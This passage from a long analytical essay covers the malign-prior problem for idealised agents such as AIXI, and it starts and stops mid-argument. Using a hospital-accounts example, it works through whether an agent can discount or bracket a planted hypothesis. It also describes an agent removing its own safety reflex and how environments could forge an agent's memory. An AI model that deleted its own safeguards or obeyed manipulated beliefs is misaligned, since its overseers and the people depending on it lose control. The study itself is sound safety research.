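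If ε = 0.01, the punishing environment has about 99 percent of the weight after normalisation and the original mixture has about 1 percent. Suppose the foolish policy earns an average reward of 0.02 and some other policy would earn the maximum of 1 in the original mixture. The foolish policy has an expected value of 0.02, because it earns the same reward in both parts of the new mixture. Deviating earns nothing in the punishing environment and at most 1 in the original mixture, so its expected value is at most about 0.0099, and AIXI sticks to the foolish policy.

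The agent also never finds out that it was wrong. Both parts give the same probability to everything it observes while it follows the policy, so Bayes' rule leaves their relative weights unchanged. As Leike and Hutter put it, AIXI learns to predict the value of the actions it takes, but generally not of those it doesn't take. It abandons the policy only if it expects almost no reward from following it. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves a version of this result for classes of environments that don't include the mixture, by adding for each environment a copy that punishes leaving the policy and has much more weight.

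The punishing environment need not contain any agents, so it need not be malign. But the theorem shows that the problem arises for a well-defined agent that considers every computable environment and calculates without error. The second premise matters most here. If the agent's model comes only from its prior and its observations, and the agent is too cautious to make the observations that would correct the prior, then the prior determines what the agent does.

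### Ignoring a hypothesis and giving it less weight

A simplified version of the hospital example shows what ignoring a hypothesis would involve. Suppose that carrying on as usual is worth 10 if the ordinary hypothesis is true and −10¹⁰ if the malign one is, and that complying with the stranger is worth 0 either way. If m is the weight of the malign hypothesis, then

EU(carry on) = (1 − m) × 10 − m × 10,000,000,000

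EU(comply) = 0

The agent carries on only if the first line is greater than 0, which happens when m is less than about one in a billion.

| Weight of the malign hypothesis | Expected utility of carrying on | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | about −9,990 | Comply |
| One in a hundred million | about −90 | Comply |
| One in ten billion | about 9 | Carry on |
| Zero | 10 | Carry on |

Suppose the agent leaves the weight at one in a million but ignores the malign hypothesis by deleting the second term from the first line. It then carries on, as it would if the weight were zero. For this decision, ignoring the hypothesis has the same effect as giving it a weight below one in a billion.

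The same holds for any number of hypotheses. An agent that drops hypothesis j ranks actions by the sum of wᵢUᵢ(a) over the others. Dividing every action's sum by the positive number 1 − wⱼ makes the remaining weights add up to 1 and doesn't change the ranking. The agent is therefore still ranking actions by an ordinary expected utility, with weight zero on hypothesis j and wᵢ/(1 − wⱼ) on each of the others.

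The agent would have reached these same weights if its prior had given hypothesis j no weight, because under Bayes' rule the ratios among the other hypotheses don't depend on j. An agent that drops a hypothesis therefore behaves from then on like one that never considered it. An agent that only discounts the hypothesis, say by dividing its weight by ten thousand, behaves like one whose prior gave it ten thousand times less weight relative to the rest.

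This algebra allows an agent to ignore a hypothesis by leaving its term out of the sum. But the agent then still relies on a world model, the old one with different weights, and somebody has to choose those weights. In a real mixture, no hypothesis is labelled as malign the way one is in the table. If the agent drops every hypothesis that predicts a loss of more than a billion from carrying on, it will also drop a true one that predicts an explosion in the oxygen store. To choose more carefully, the agent would have to judge which hypotheses to distrust, and it can only do so using its own beliefs.

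Dropping a hypothesis completely is also permanent. Bayes' rule changes weights by multiplication, so a weight of zero stays at zero whatever the agent observes later. The agent could watch the oxygen store burn and still not believe the hypothesis that predicted it. If the agent instead reduced the weight to one in ten billion, about 33 bits of evidence would bring the hypothesis back to even odds.

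### What Savage's theorem adds

The algebra assumes an agent that already has weights and utilities. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the statistician Leonard Savage derived both probabilities and utilities from choices alone. *On rereading Savage* (2021) compares his result with two others. One, which goes back to Ramsey and de Finetti, takes money as a given measure of value and derives probabilities from coherent betting. The other, by von Neumann and Morgenstern, takes probabilities as given and derives utilities from preferences. *A summary of Savage's foundations for probability* presents deriving both at once as an advantage over betting arguments, which seem to assume some form of expected utility from the start.

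In Savage's theory, an act is a function that assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world. The axioms constrain the agent's preferences among acts. For example, the agent must be able to compare any two acts, and if two acts have the same outcomes in some states, its preference between them must depend only on the other states. If an agent satisfies all the axioms, there is a probability function and a utility function such that the agent always prefers the act with the higher expected utility. The probability function is unique, and, as the encyclopedia article *Decision Theory* explains, so is the utility function once its unit and zero are fixed.

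One can therefore find an agent's effective beliefs by offering it choices. Suppose it must choose between a prize if the malign hypothesis is true and the same prize if a fair coin lands heads thirty times in a row. If it prefers to bet on the coin, it treats the malign hypothesis as less likely than thirty heads, which has a probability of just under one in a billion. Given the utilities in the example, it would carry on.

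The theorem also gives a precise meaning to ignoring a hypothesis. Savage calls an event null if the agent is indifferent between any two acts that differ only in what happens if the event occurs, and a null event always has probability zero. An agent that fully ignores the malign hypothesis treats its truth as a null event, so it acts as if the hypothesis had probability zero, whatever it reports believing. For example, it would accept a penny in exchange for losing 10¹⁰ if the hypothesis were true.

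But Savage's theorem describes an agent's choices and leaves open how the agent makes them. One agent might give the malign hypothesis a weight of zero. Another might give it a weight of one in a million but have a routine that deletes it from every sum before the agent acts. Both make the same choices, so the theorem assigns them the same probabilities, even though the second agent would still report one in a million if asked for its forecast. Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson point out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* that the derived probabilities need not be the agent's actual beliefs, and that some other formula might match its psychology better. They still think the best explanation of such preferences is usually that the agent has those beliefs and desires. This inference fails for the second agent, because inspecting it would reveal the routine.

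If an agent's "beliefs" are the probabilities inferred from its choices, the claim that it can't act independently of them is nearly true by definition for any agent that satisfies Savage's axioms. The claim is false if "beliefs" means the weights stored in the agent's world model, since the second agent acts against those weights all the time. The argument from the four premises depends on the stored weights, because that is where the malign hypothesis has its influence. It therefore also requires the assumption that the agent's choice rule uses the stored weights unchanged, as the standard agent's does by construction.

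The derived probabilities have other limits. Savage requires that an outcome have the same value in every state. Without this requirement, the same choices could be those of an agent that takes the malign hypothesis seriously but doesn't care what happens if it is true, since expected utility depends only on the product of weight and utility. Savage also requires preferences about every possible act, including nonsensical ones, such as paying the wages in full in a state where the hospital has no money. Some critics consider this the main problem with the theorem, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, although others have proved similar results without the requirement. Some agents don't satisfy the axioms, including most that choose the act with the best worst case.

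A single choice reveals very little. If the hospital agent has the utilities in the example and carries on, an observer can infer only that its effective weight for the malign hypothesis is below one in a billion for this decision. *The limits of predicting agents from behaviour* derives bounds on how reliably beliefs inferred from behaviour can predict what an agent will do in unfamiliar situations, assuming that a world model guides the agent. If the second agent's deleting routine works only for decisions about money, an observer who has watched it handle the hospital's accounts will be wrong about what it does when a similar prediction concerns the operating theatre.

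### Reflexes, defaults and random choice

Taken literally, the fourth premise is false. An agent could list its actions in alphabetical order and always take the first. No malign hypothesis could change this ranking, because it uses no beliefs about the world. The argument requires a narrower premise, that no ranking of actions *by their results* is independent of all beliefs. This is hard to dispute, but it allows for agents that sometimes choose on some other basis.

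The most useful exception is a fixed reflex, such as the rule against sending away more than a tenth of the reserve. But somebody had to judge that the rule was safe. Suppose that obeying a false warning does 100 units of harm and disobeying a true one does 1,000,000. Disobeying all such warnings is then better than obeying them all only if fewer than about one in 10,000 are true. Designers who install the rule are relying on an estimate of that fraction, from their own experience or somebody else's, so the agent still depends on beliefs, though they are other people's and were formed earlier.

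This can help because the designers have their own world models, and a malign hypothesis in the agent's world model may have no weight in theirs. They could also have made their estimate before anyone had a reason to influence it. However, the reflex can't respond to anything they failed to foresee.

Default actions work in a similar way. An agent might have a rule to do nothing whenever its forecasts become extreme. But someone has to decide what counts as doing nothing, and for an agent that runs a hospital's accounts, it means the staff go unpaid. Doing nothing is a safe default only if inaction does little harm. Switching the agent off and handing the accounts to a clerk might be a better default, but only if someone is available to do that job.

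An agent can also avoid its model's influence by choosing at random. If it picks uniformly from a thousand possible actions and only one of them sends away the reserve, it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of taking the action that the malign hypothesis promotes. But most of the other 999 actions are also bad for the hospital, so few people would want an agent that always chose this way.

Such a choice could still decide everything an agent does if its model gave no guidance. Leike and Hutter prove that this can happen to an AIXI with a finite lifetime. They define the prior using an unusual universal computer on which every program begins with a string of scrambling bits, one for each step of the agent's life. In the simplest case, the agent has two actions at each step, and a scrambling bit of 1 swaps them. All the scrambling strings have equal weight, so on average both actions do equally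 well and every policy is optimal. AIXI's behaviour then depends entirely on its tie-breaking rule, which involves no beliefs but determines what the agent does only because its beliefs favour no action.

Randomness is more helpful in small amounts, as a way to collect evidence. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* notes that better exploration, for example through Thompson sampling, can reduce the harm from a dogmatic prior. A Thompson sampler draws one hypothesis at random, with probability equal to its posterior weight, and acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true. In the example where the malign hypothesis has a weight of one in a million, the standard agent complies every time, whereas a Thompson sampler would comply after about one draw in a million, because the size of the predicted loss doesn't affect which hypothesis it draws.

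With the dogmatic prior from the earlier example, a Thompson sampler would draw something other than the punishing environment about one time in a hundred. It would then probably deviate from the foolish policy, and the first reward above zero would refute the punishing environment. But if the punishment were real, the agent would lose all the reward it could have earned from then on. Exploration is wise only if the agent can recover from its mistakes, and someone has to judge whether that is true of the world it is in. Thompson sampling also gives little protection while the malign hypothesis has most of the weight, since the agent would comply after most draws.

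### Habits without a model

The first premise can also fail, since many creatures and machines seem to act without modelling anything. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can emerge from direct loops between perception and action. An agent that pays wages on the last Friday of each month out of habit doesn't forecast the result, so a malign hypothesis can't affect the payment by corrupting a forecast.

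A theorem limits how capable an agent that ignores its world model can be. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers agents that are given goals made up of up to n sub-goals in sequence. It assumes only that, for every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. It proves that anyone who knows how the agent would act on each goal can work out an approximate model of its environment.

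The method is to offer the agent a choice between incompatible sub-goals and see which it pursues. To estimate the chance that pressing a button opens a door, for example, one could ask the agent to press it 100 times and get the door to open either at most k times or more than k times. A competent agent pursues the likelier alternative. If it switches when k is about 70, the chance is about 0.7. The error in the estimate is at most

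√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

where P is the true probability. For an agent that can handle 101 sub-goals and succeeds at least half as often as the best possible agent, the error is at most 0.1 for an event with a probability of one half.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to environments that are partly hidden or random. An agent that can pursue many long-term goals must behave as though it had learned how its environment works, even if its designers never gave it a separate world model. Relying on habit is therefore not a general way around the first premise. But Richens and colleagues prove that the result doesn't extend to purely myopic agents, which optimise only for what happens immediately after their next action. Even if such an agent acts perfectly, its behaviour doesn't usefully narrow down the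 probabilities in its environment, so a simple reflex agent can do without a model.

The theorem supports the argument about malign hypotheses less than it seems to. Like Savage's theorem, it shows that an observer could recover a model from the agent's behaviour, but not that the agent consults one. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) remarks that the term "world model" is ambiguous and that even a policy can count as implicitly containing one. If every policy counts, the first premise is true by definition, but it no longer implies that the agent has a mixture of hypotheses for simulators to influence.

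The error bound is also loose for rare events. For the same agent and an event with a probability of one in a billion, the formula allows an error of about six in a million, more than 6,000 times the probability. As Richens and colleagues point out, an agent with limited competence doesn't need to learn about very unlikely transitions. Yet the choice in the worked example depends on whether a weight is above or below one in a billion. A competent agent might have no settled estimate that precise. If so, nobody could predict from its ordinary competence how it would respond to a very unlikely but enormous threat.

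They also assume that the agent can get from any state of its environment to any other. This excludes irreversible actions, the ones that make malign hypotheses most dangerous.

### Which agents the argument binds

The argument applies fully to an agent that chooses every action by its expected result, predicts those results with a single mixture of hypotheses, and uses the mixture's weights unchanged. Examples are AIXI and any agent that combines the Solomonoff prior with causal, evidential or updateless decision theory. Such an agent will act on a malign hypothesis if the hypothesis has enough weight, given the stakes it predicts.

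The argument doesn't apply to an agent that acts only on reflexes or short-term habits, though such an agent can't do very much. Most known agents act partly on habit. A person who is suddenly convinced that they must give away their savings may wait until the next day simply because they always do. One participant in the discussion of Wyeth's essay expects the first superintelligent machines to be similar. They would reason with many rough heuristics, which people call common sense, and would resist such manipulation for the same reasons people do. They would adopt a formal theory of how to reason only after thinking hard about problems like this one.

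This is a prediction about how people will build machines, and it is compatible with the argument. Common sense would protect these machines as a reflex does, because evolution, training or experience settled on the heuristics before the malign hypothesis became important. Whether the protection lasts depends on what the machine can change about itself. Suppose the hospital agent has a reflex to carry on regardless of what its model predicts, but can also edit its own rules. If it evaluates the reflex using its world model, which gives the malign hypothesis a weight of one in a million, it will calculate that keeping the reflex is worth about −9,990 and removing it is worth 0, so it will remove the reflex and then comply.

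## Whether an agent can judge its own beliefs to be adversarial

Before an agent can drop a hypothesis or reduce its weight, it has to decide which hypothesis to distrust. The participant who argued that agents can't act independently of their beliefs also asked how an agent could decide that its beliefs are adversarial, since that judgment would be another belief.

Suppose the hospital agent believes that somebody planted its forecast of ruin. It might support this with a second belief, that real financial disasters give more warning, and support the second with a third, that its records of past disasters are accurate. The chain must stop at an unsupported belief, return to a belief the agent has already used, or go on forever. Any belief has this problem, and people usually manage despite it. The hospital agent is worse off because simulators may have chosen the beliefs that the others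 depend on. An assumption that is false by accident is unlikely to protect the forecast, but simulators could easily choose a false assumption that does.

### Immodesty

In *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971), David Lewis asks how someone could choose a method for turning evidence into degrees of belief. To choose the most accurate one, they would have to estimate each method's accuracy, which also requires such a method. Lewis compares this to consumer magazines that rank consumer magazines. The rankings can help a reader choose a magazine only if the reader has already decided whose rankings to trust.

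Lewis calls a method immodest if, by its own estimates, it is at least as accurate as any rival. Trusting a method that isn't immodest would be unreasonable, because anyone who trusted its estimates would switch to a rival that they rated as more accurate. Immodesty is necessary for trust but not sufficient, because it is easy to achieve. Lewis borrows the example of a fortune-teller who looked into a crystal ball to find out whether crystal-gazing is reliable, and saw that it was.

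Lewis also found a case where the only immodest method is a bad one. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap had described a family of methods that add some number of imaginary observations to a sample, divided equally among the possible kinds, and predict from the resulting frequencies. Suppose ravens can only be black or white, and someone has seen one black raven. A method that adds two imaginary ravens gives a probability of 2/3 that the next raven is black, while a method that adds none gives a probability of 1. Lewis proved that, on a measure of accuracy Carnap used, exactly one method in the family is immodest for any given sample. If everything in the sample is of one kind, the immodest method is the one that adds no imaginary observations, so it gives a probability of 1 that the next observation will be of that kind.

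The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) explains a more general result from later work on accuracy. A scoring rule assigns a penalty to a credence, or degree of belief, once the truth is known. Under the Brier score, the penalty is the squared difference between the credence and the truth value, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false.

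Suppose the agent has a credence of 0.7 that admissions will rise this winter. If it reports 0.7, the penalty will be 0.09 if admissions rise and 0.49 if they don't, so it expects a penalty of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If it reports 0.5, the penalty is 0.25 either way. Reporting 0.9 also has an expected penalty of 0.25. In general, an agent with credence p that reports x expects a penalty of

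p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = p(1 − p) + (x − p)²

The last term is zero only when x = p, so the agent expects its own credence to score better than any other number. A scoring rule with this property is called strictly proper. Under any such rule, an agent whose credences obey the laws of probability expects them to be more accurate than any other particular set of credences.

Suppose a malign hypothesis has raised the agent's credence in ruin to 0.99, and a human onlooker recommends 0.01. The agent expects a penalty of about 0.01 if it keeps its credence and about 0.97 if it adopts the onlooker's. It will therefore never take the advice if it decides by its own expectations about accuracy.

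The result depends on the scoring rule. If the penalty were the distance from the truth, an agent with a credence of 0.7 would expect a penalty of 0.42 from reporting 0.7 and 0.3 from reporting certainty. The philosopher James Joyce defends strict propriety by arguing that any coherent set of credences is the only rational response to some possible evidence, so a good measure shouldn't lead an agent with those credences to expect others to do as well. Alan Hájek has criticised this argument. Levinstein gives a more practical reason in *A Pragmatist’s Guide to Epistemic Utility*. An agent that scores its credences by the losses it expects from decisions based on them will use a strictly proper rule, so immodesty matters even to agents that care only about results.

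The result also compares the agent's credences only with other credences in the same propositions, as *Generalized Immodesty Principles in Epistemic Utility Theory* (2023) points out. It doesn't imply that the agent's list of hypotheses is better than a longer list.

Immodesty also doesn't prevent the agent from deferring to somebody better informed. Suppose the agent thinks an auditor's answer about whether admissions will rise has a 95 percent chance of being right. It expects a penalty of 0.05 if it adopts that answer and 0.21 if it keeps its own credence. This is consistent with immodesty because the agent doesn't yet know what the auditor will say. But the 95 percent figure comes from the agent's own world model, and a malign hypothesis could lower it.

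If an agent updates by Bayes' rule, its expected future credence in any claim H equals its present credence, because P(H) is the sum of P(o) × P(H given o) over every possible observation o. The agent therefore cannot expect to become, on average, more suspicious of its beliefs than it is now.

This result assumes that the agent's credences are coherent and that only new observations will change them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* mentions Ulysses, who knew in advance that the Sirens would impair his judgment and so had no reason to defer to his future self. If the hospital agent foresaw tampering, it could likewise expect its future forecasts to be wrong, but it would need a reliable model now to foresee it.

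### Suspecting tampering

An immodest agent can still distrust part of itself. Suppose the hospital agent treats its forecasting system as an instrument that someone might have interfered with. Before reading today's forecast, it gives tampering a probability of 0.01. It thinks that a system under someone else's control would predict disaster with a probability of 0.5, and that an untouched system would do so with a probability of only 0.0001. The system then predicts disaster, and Bayes' rule gives

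P(tampering given the forecast) = (0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.98

The agent is now about 98 percent sure of tampering. If the forecast had been normal, the probability would have fallen to about 0.5 percent. The agent had expected a disaster forecast about 0.5 percent of the time, so the weighted average of the two probabilities is still 1 percent. Its suspicion can therefore rise steeply even though it couldn't have expected a rise beforehand.

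An agent would reason the same way about a swindler's letter. But the three starting numbers come from the agent's world model, so a malign hypothesis can influence them. Suppose a malign hypothesis has about 5 percent of the weight, implies that nobody has tampered with anything, and gives the disaster forecast a probability of 1. This alone raises the probability of such a forecast, given no tampering, from 0.0001 to about 0.05. Other hypotheses could also lower the prior probability of tampering.

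| Prior probability of tampering | Probability of the forecast without tampering | Probability of tampering after the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 98% |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 9% |
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 33% |
| 0.0001 | 0.05 | 0.1% |

Simulators can therefore let the agent consider tampering, as long as they make it a poor explanation of what the agent sees. They could also exploit an overly suspicious agent by making a true warning about a fire look planted.

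Even in the first row, the agent may comply, because a 2 percent chance of losing ten billion is an expected loss of 200 million.

### Setting one's own reasoning aside

Philosophers discuss a similar problem using the term "higher-order evidence", which means evidence about how reliable one's own reasoning is. In *Higher-Order Evidence*, David Christensen (2010) imagines a volunteer who is told in a simple logic puzzle that all bulls are fierce and Ferdinand is not a fierce bull, and correctly concludes that Ferdinand is not a bull. The volunteer then learns that the coffee they drank contained a drug. About 80 percent of people are susceptible to it, and they almost always get such puzzles wrong while feeling normal. Christensen argues that the volunteer should become much less confident in the conclusion, even if the drug had no effect on them.

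The volunteer might reply that the answer is obviously right, that the drug would have produced a wrong one, and that the volunteer must therefore be immune. This argument seems absurd, especially if the volunteer has watched videos of drugged people insisting that they were immune. Yet it isn't circular in the usual sense, because none of its premises assumes immunity. To rule it out, Christensen proposes that the volunteer must at least partly "bracket" the original reasons for the answer, which means setting them aside while still aware of them.

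Bracketing would let the hospital agent reject one of its own beliefs. If it learned that someone may have tampered with its forecasting system, it would judge the system's reliability without using the forecast. It couldn't use the predicted ruin as evidence that the forecast is genuine.

However, bracketing doesn't fit easily with Bayes' rule. Christensen describes a scientist who will get the result of an experiment on Monday. On Sunday, the scientist thinks that a positive result would make a certain hypothesis very probable, whether or not someone drugs Monday's coffee. On Monday, the result is positive and the scientist learns that the coffee was drugged. The scientist should now be unsure of the hypothesis, because working out what the result means requires the reasoning that the drug may have damaged. But Bayes' rule seems to require the scientist to consider the hypothesis very probable.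 Christensen allows that a better theory of beliefs about one's own place in time might reconcile bracketing with Bayes' rule. Without such a theory, the standard agent would need an extra rule to bracket anything.

An agent that brackets its reasons will also sometimes give up a true belief. The volunteer does so if the drug had no effect, and the hospital agent would if its forecast were genuine. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence*, Sophie Horowitz and Miriam Schoenfield argue that this makes higher-order evidence predictably misleading for an ideally rational thinker, because such a thinker has already drawn the right conclusion and taking the new evidence into account can only lead the thinker away from it.

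The agent must also have enough left to judge with after setting its reasons aside. Adam Elga argues that someone who set aside all their moral beliefs would have too little left to judge whether those beliefs were reliable, so this kind of doubt can only be local. The same article describes two versions of the bracketing rule. One requires people to revise a belief unless they have good independent reason to trust it, and the other only if they have good independent reason to think it mistaken. If all of an agent's beliefs come from a single world model, it has no independent reasons of either kind, so it would have to doubt everything under the first version and nothing under the second.

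### Keeping a belief that one distrusts

The agent might instead keep predicting ruin while believing that its evidence doesn't support the prediction. Philosophers call this epistemic akrasia. Some of them think it can be rational, because evidence about the world should determine what a person believes about the world, and evidence about the person's reasoning should determine what they believe about their reasoning.

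Horowitz objects that this leads to strange conclusions. Suppose a pilot works out that she has enough fuel to reach a distant airport. She then realizes that she is flying high enough for thin air to impair her reasoning without her noticing. If she remains confident about the fuel but thinks her evidence doesn't support that confidence, she has to conclude that she got lucky. If this happens repeatedly, she can count each conclusion as a success and eventually decide, from her long record of being right, that the air never affected her.

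The hospital agent could make the same mistake. If it used its world model to decide whether earlier forecasts about unobserved events were correct, the model would appear to have an excellent record. That record would not be evidence about the model's reliability, because the same model would have produced both the forecasts and the verdicts.

But some cases of akrasia seem reasonable. In Timothy Williamson's example, a person looks at a clock with no marks on its face, whose minute hand jumps from one minute to the next. The hand is at 20 minutes past, but she can't rule out 19 or 21. Suppose the right response is a credence of 0.5 in the hand's true position and 0.25 in each of its neighbours. If she responds correctly, her credence in 20 is 0.5. But if the hand were at 19 or 21, the right credence in 20 would be only 0.25, so her estimate of the right credence is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25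 = 0.375. Although her credence is right, she thinks it is as likely to be too high as to be right, and that it can't be too low.

Philosophers still disagree about how far such examples extend. Hawthorne, Isaacs and Lasonen-Aarnio (2021), in *The rationality of epistemic akrasia*, present several families of counterexamples to the claim that akrasia is always irrational. Christensen also defends some akratic beliefs in *Epistemic Akrasia* (2022). *Epistemic Akrasia and Treacherous Propositions*, however, argues that nobody should be akratic. It criticises the usual objections to akrasia for relying on odd consequences for action and assertion, which don't explain what is wrong with the belief itself.

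Whoever is right, akrasia wouldn't help the hospital agent much. The agent's choice rule would still use the forecast unchanged, so it would send the money to the stranger while believing that its evidence didn't support doing so.

### Agents that are unsure of their own credences

Coherence limits how much an agent can doubt a belief while keeping it. If the hospital agent's credence in ruin is 0.99, it can assign a probability of at most 0.01 to the possibility that it is confident of ruin and wrong, because it would be wrong only if ruin didn't happen. An agent that gives a malign hypothesis more probability must therefore give less to the possibility that the hypothesis is false.

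An anti-expert about a claim believes it if it is false and doesn't believe it if it is true. The philosopher Roy Sorensen pointed out that consistent people who know exactly what they believe can't think they are anti-experts about a particular claim. Andy Egan and Elga extended this to degrees of belief and to people with good but imperfect knowledge of their own beliefs. They conclude that someone with evidence of being an anti-expert should change the belief, and then think that they used to be an anti-expert. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on self-doubt objects that a person who never doubts their present belief has no reason to change it.

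An agent that doesn't yet know its own credence can still think that the opposite of whatever its system predicts about the wages will probably happen. Once it reads the prediction, it can't both adopt it and keep expecting the opposite. But it can treat the prediction as a reading from an unreliable instrument and form a different belief.

The same article describes a precise way to do this using a calibration curve, which shows how often claims turn out to be true at each level of confidence. If events that an agent gives a credence of 0.9 happen only 60 percent of the time, the agent can lower its credence in the next such event to 0.6. This self-doubt is coherent as long as the agent is at least slightly unsure either what its credence is or how reliable it is.

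An agent can therefore use calibration to correct its own habitual errors, such as too much optimism about winter admissions. But calibration requires a record of past errors, and a malign hypothesis may make no errors before the decision its simulators care about.

### Doubts that undermine themselves

In his *Meditations* (1641), Descartes imagines a demon that devotes all its power to misleading him. He wanted to suspend every belief he could doubt and rebuild his knowledge on secure foundations. He argued that a good God exists and wouldn't let him be wrong about what he perceives clearly and distinctly. Antoine Arnauld, a theologian and philosopher, objected that Descartes had relied on clear and distinct perceptions to prove that God exists.

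The hospital agent could follow Descartes and suspend all its beliefs, and would then no longer accept the malign forecast. But it would also have no idea what paying the wages would do, or whether the auditors existed, so it would have no basis for choosing an action. To recover any of these beliefs, it would have to use reasoning it also doubted.

The physicist Sean Carroll has a more selective way of rejecting hypotheses. Some theories of cosmology imply that random fluctuations in an extremely old universe would produce vast numbers of short-lived brains with false memories. These Boltzmann brains would greatly outnumber ordinary observers, so someone who accepted such a theory should conclude that they are probably one. Their memories of physics experiments would then be random, and they would have no reason to accept the theory. Carroll calls such theories cognitively unstable and proposes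 to reject them because they can't be both true and justifiably believed.

This test would let an agent reject a hypothesis without evidence against it. The rejected hypothesis could still be true, because the argument shows only that nobody could have good reason to believe an unstable theory. The test also goes beyond Bayes' rule, which would leave the theory's weight unchanged.

Malign hypotheses may pass Carroll's test, which rejects a hypothesis if accepting it undermines the reasons for believing it. Random fluctuations produce memories that have nothing to do with the past, whereas simulators reproduce the agent's observations carefully. And if a malign hypothesis gets its weight from the length of its shortest program, accepting it doesn't remove that support. The hypothesis would fail the test only if it implied that the simulators had interfered with the reasoning that led the agent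 to it. Simulators who wanted the agent to believe in them would have good reason not to interfere.

### Agents whose memory can be altered

So far, the agent has been able to trust its records. In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (2012), Orseau and Ring consider an environment that can change an agent's memory of its past actions and observations at any step, but leaves its program intact. Their agents are idealised ones like AIXI, with unlimited computing power.

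An agent can detect some forged histories. A deterministic agent always does the same thing when it has the same memory, so it can work out what it would have done at each step of its history. If the history contains an action it wouldn't have taken, the history must be false.

But an environment can forge a history that passes this check. Orseau and Ring prove this with an environment that lets the agent act normally for a fixed number of steps, erases the later half of those steps, changes the last remaining observation, and then repeats the process. Every action left in the history is one the agent would have taken, so the history passes the check even though the number of alterations keeps growing.

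A reliable clock would reveal the missing steps, but Orseau and Ring argue that an environment could still deceive some agents with clocks any number of times. An agent that seeks rewards or accurate predictions can settle into predictable behaviour, and the environment can then invent a complete past of the right length, with the right actions. They think an agent that seeks knowledge would do better. It chooses actions to rule out as many possible environments as it can, and an environment that can't predict those actions can't keep forging them, so it could make only a finite number of undetected changes. This argument isn't a full proof, because they would still need to show that the environment couldn't turn a real history into a convincing false one by some simple transformation.

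Random behaviour can also help an agent that doesn't detect that its memory is being altered. Suppose an agent has two actions, and the environment gives it the same memory every time until it acts differently from how it acted at the second step. Only a different action earns a reward. A deterministic agent always responds to the same memory with the same action, so it never earns a reward. An agent that tosses a coin earns one about half the time. However, tossing a coin makes it harder for the agent to check its history, because it can't work out afterwards how past tosses should have landed. Orseau and Ring leave open how such an agent could do this.

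Orseau and Ring also try to design an agent that knows its memory may be false, but they run into a regress. To choose an action, this agent must predict what it will do after receiving its next memory. But its future self won't know how it got that memory, so it will have to consider every past that could have produced it, including the choice the agent is making now. Orseau and Ring avoid the regress by averaging over all the actions the agent could have taken and giving simpler environments more weight. They suspect that no single way of assigning these weights is correct. Even with unlimited computing power, then, the agent still needs prior beliefs about who might be deceiving it and how.

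The consistency check works because the agent compares its history with its own program, which the environment can't change. The check wouldn't expose a malign hypothesis, because the hospital agent's records of its actions and observations are accurate. Only the forecast of future events is false, and the agent has no record of those events yet.

### Doubting everything and doubting one part by means of another

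The philosopher Otto Neurath compared people revising their beliefs to sailors who must rebuild their ship at sea. The sailors can replace any plank if they stand on the others, but they can't take the whole ship apart at once. In the 2008 essay *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky similarly argues that people should question even their most basic principles, such as the preference for simple explanations, but that they can only do so with the best reasoning they currently have.

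Yudkowsky admits that this gives no protection to a mind that starts with sufficiently bad principles. Suppose some creatures believed that whatever has happened most often in the past is least likely to happen again. If told that this principle had always failed them, they would take that as a reason to expect it to succeed next time. Like Lewis's fortune-teller, they would conclude from checking their method that it was sound.

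Even an agent that only partly doubts its own reasoning has to leave some principle in place. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on higher-order evidence, Maria Lasonen-Aarnio argues that if evidence can overturn any rule of reasoning, it can also overturn the rule for deciding when to set a rule aside. There must then be either an endless series of higher rules or one that no evidence can overturn. Lasonen-Aarnio concludes that higher-order evidence shouldn't overturn ordinary beliefs at all. Elga instead exempts the principle that people should take such evidence seriously from being overturned by it. The hospital agent would similarly need at least one rule for recognising tampering that it never suspected had itself been tampered with.

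It is even harder for an agent to doubt all its beliefs at once, because it would then have to doubt its reasons for doubting too. Some philosophers conclude that nobody could have good reason to distrust themselves completely. But an agent could have good reason to doubt a tenth of its reasoning, or half, or nearly all of it, and it is difficult to say at what point such reasons would stop being possible.

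Everyday self-doubt doesn't go nearly this far. Christensen (2021) gives the example of a parent who has evidence that they tend to overrate their own children's accomplishments. The parent can correct for this bias because most of what they know about other parents, and about children in general, doesn't depend on it. Likewise, the hospital agent could investigate a financial forecast by checking whether anyone had recently changed its files, if its beliefs about the files came from a different source than the forecast.

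In the standard agent, each hypothesis predicts everything the agent will observe, including the finances, the files and the auditors' report. A malign hypothesis can therefore include a false account of the files that fits its false account of the finances. The agent's only independent parts are its other hypotheses. If these hold most of the weight, they can include a correct account of where the strange forecast came from, and the agent can be almost certain that the forecast is false. But if the malign hypothesis holds most of the weight, the agent mostly believes that hypothesis's account of where the forecast came from. Any further suspicion would have to come from a part of the agent outside the mixture of hypotheses, or from somebody else, such as designers who can judge the agent's prior from the outside.

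## Refusing to reward manipulators as a policy

An agent that can't tell which of its beliefs manipulators planted might still be able to remove their incentive to plant them. Simulators spend resources on simulating an agent because they expect to change what it does. If the agent's policy is never to do what they want, they gain nothing by simulating it, so the agent has less reason to believe it is being simulated.

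A participant in the discussion of *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* states the policy as "I am not going to do what the evil super-simple-simulators want". The participant argues that simulators will try to invade the agent's prior only if the agent would act as though they had invaded it if they do and not otherwise. They gain nothing from an agent that never obeys. They also have no reason to simulate anyone if the agent would send the reserve away regardless, because they would get the money anyway.

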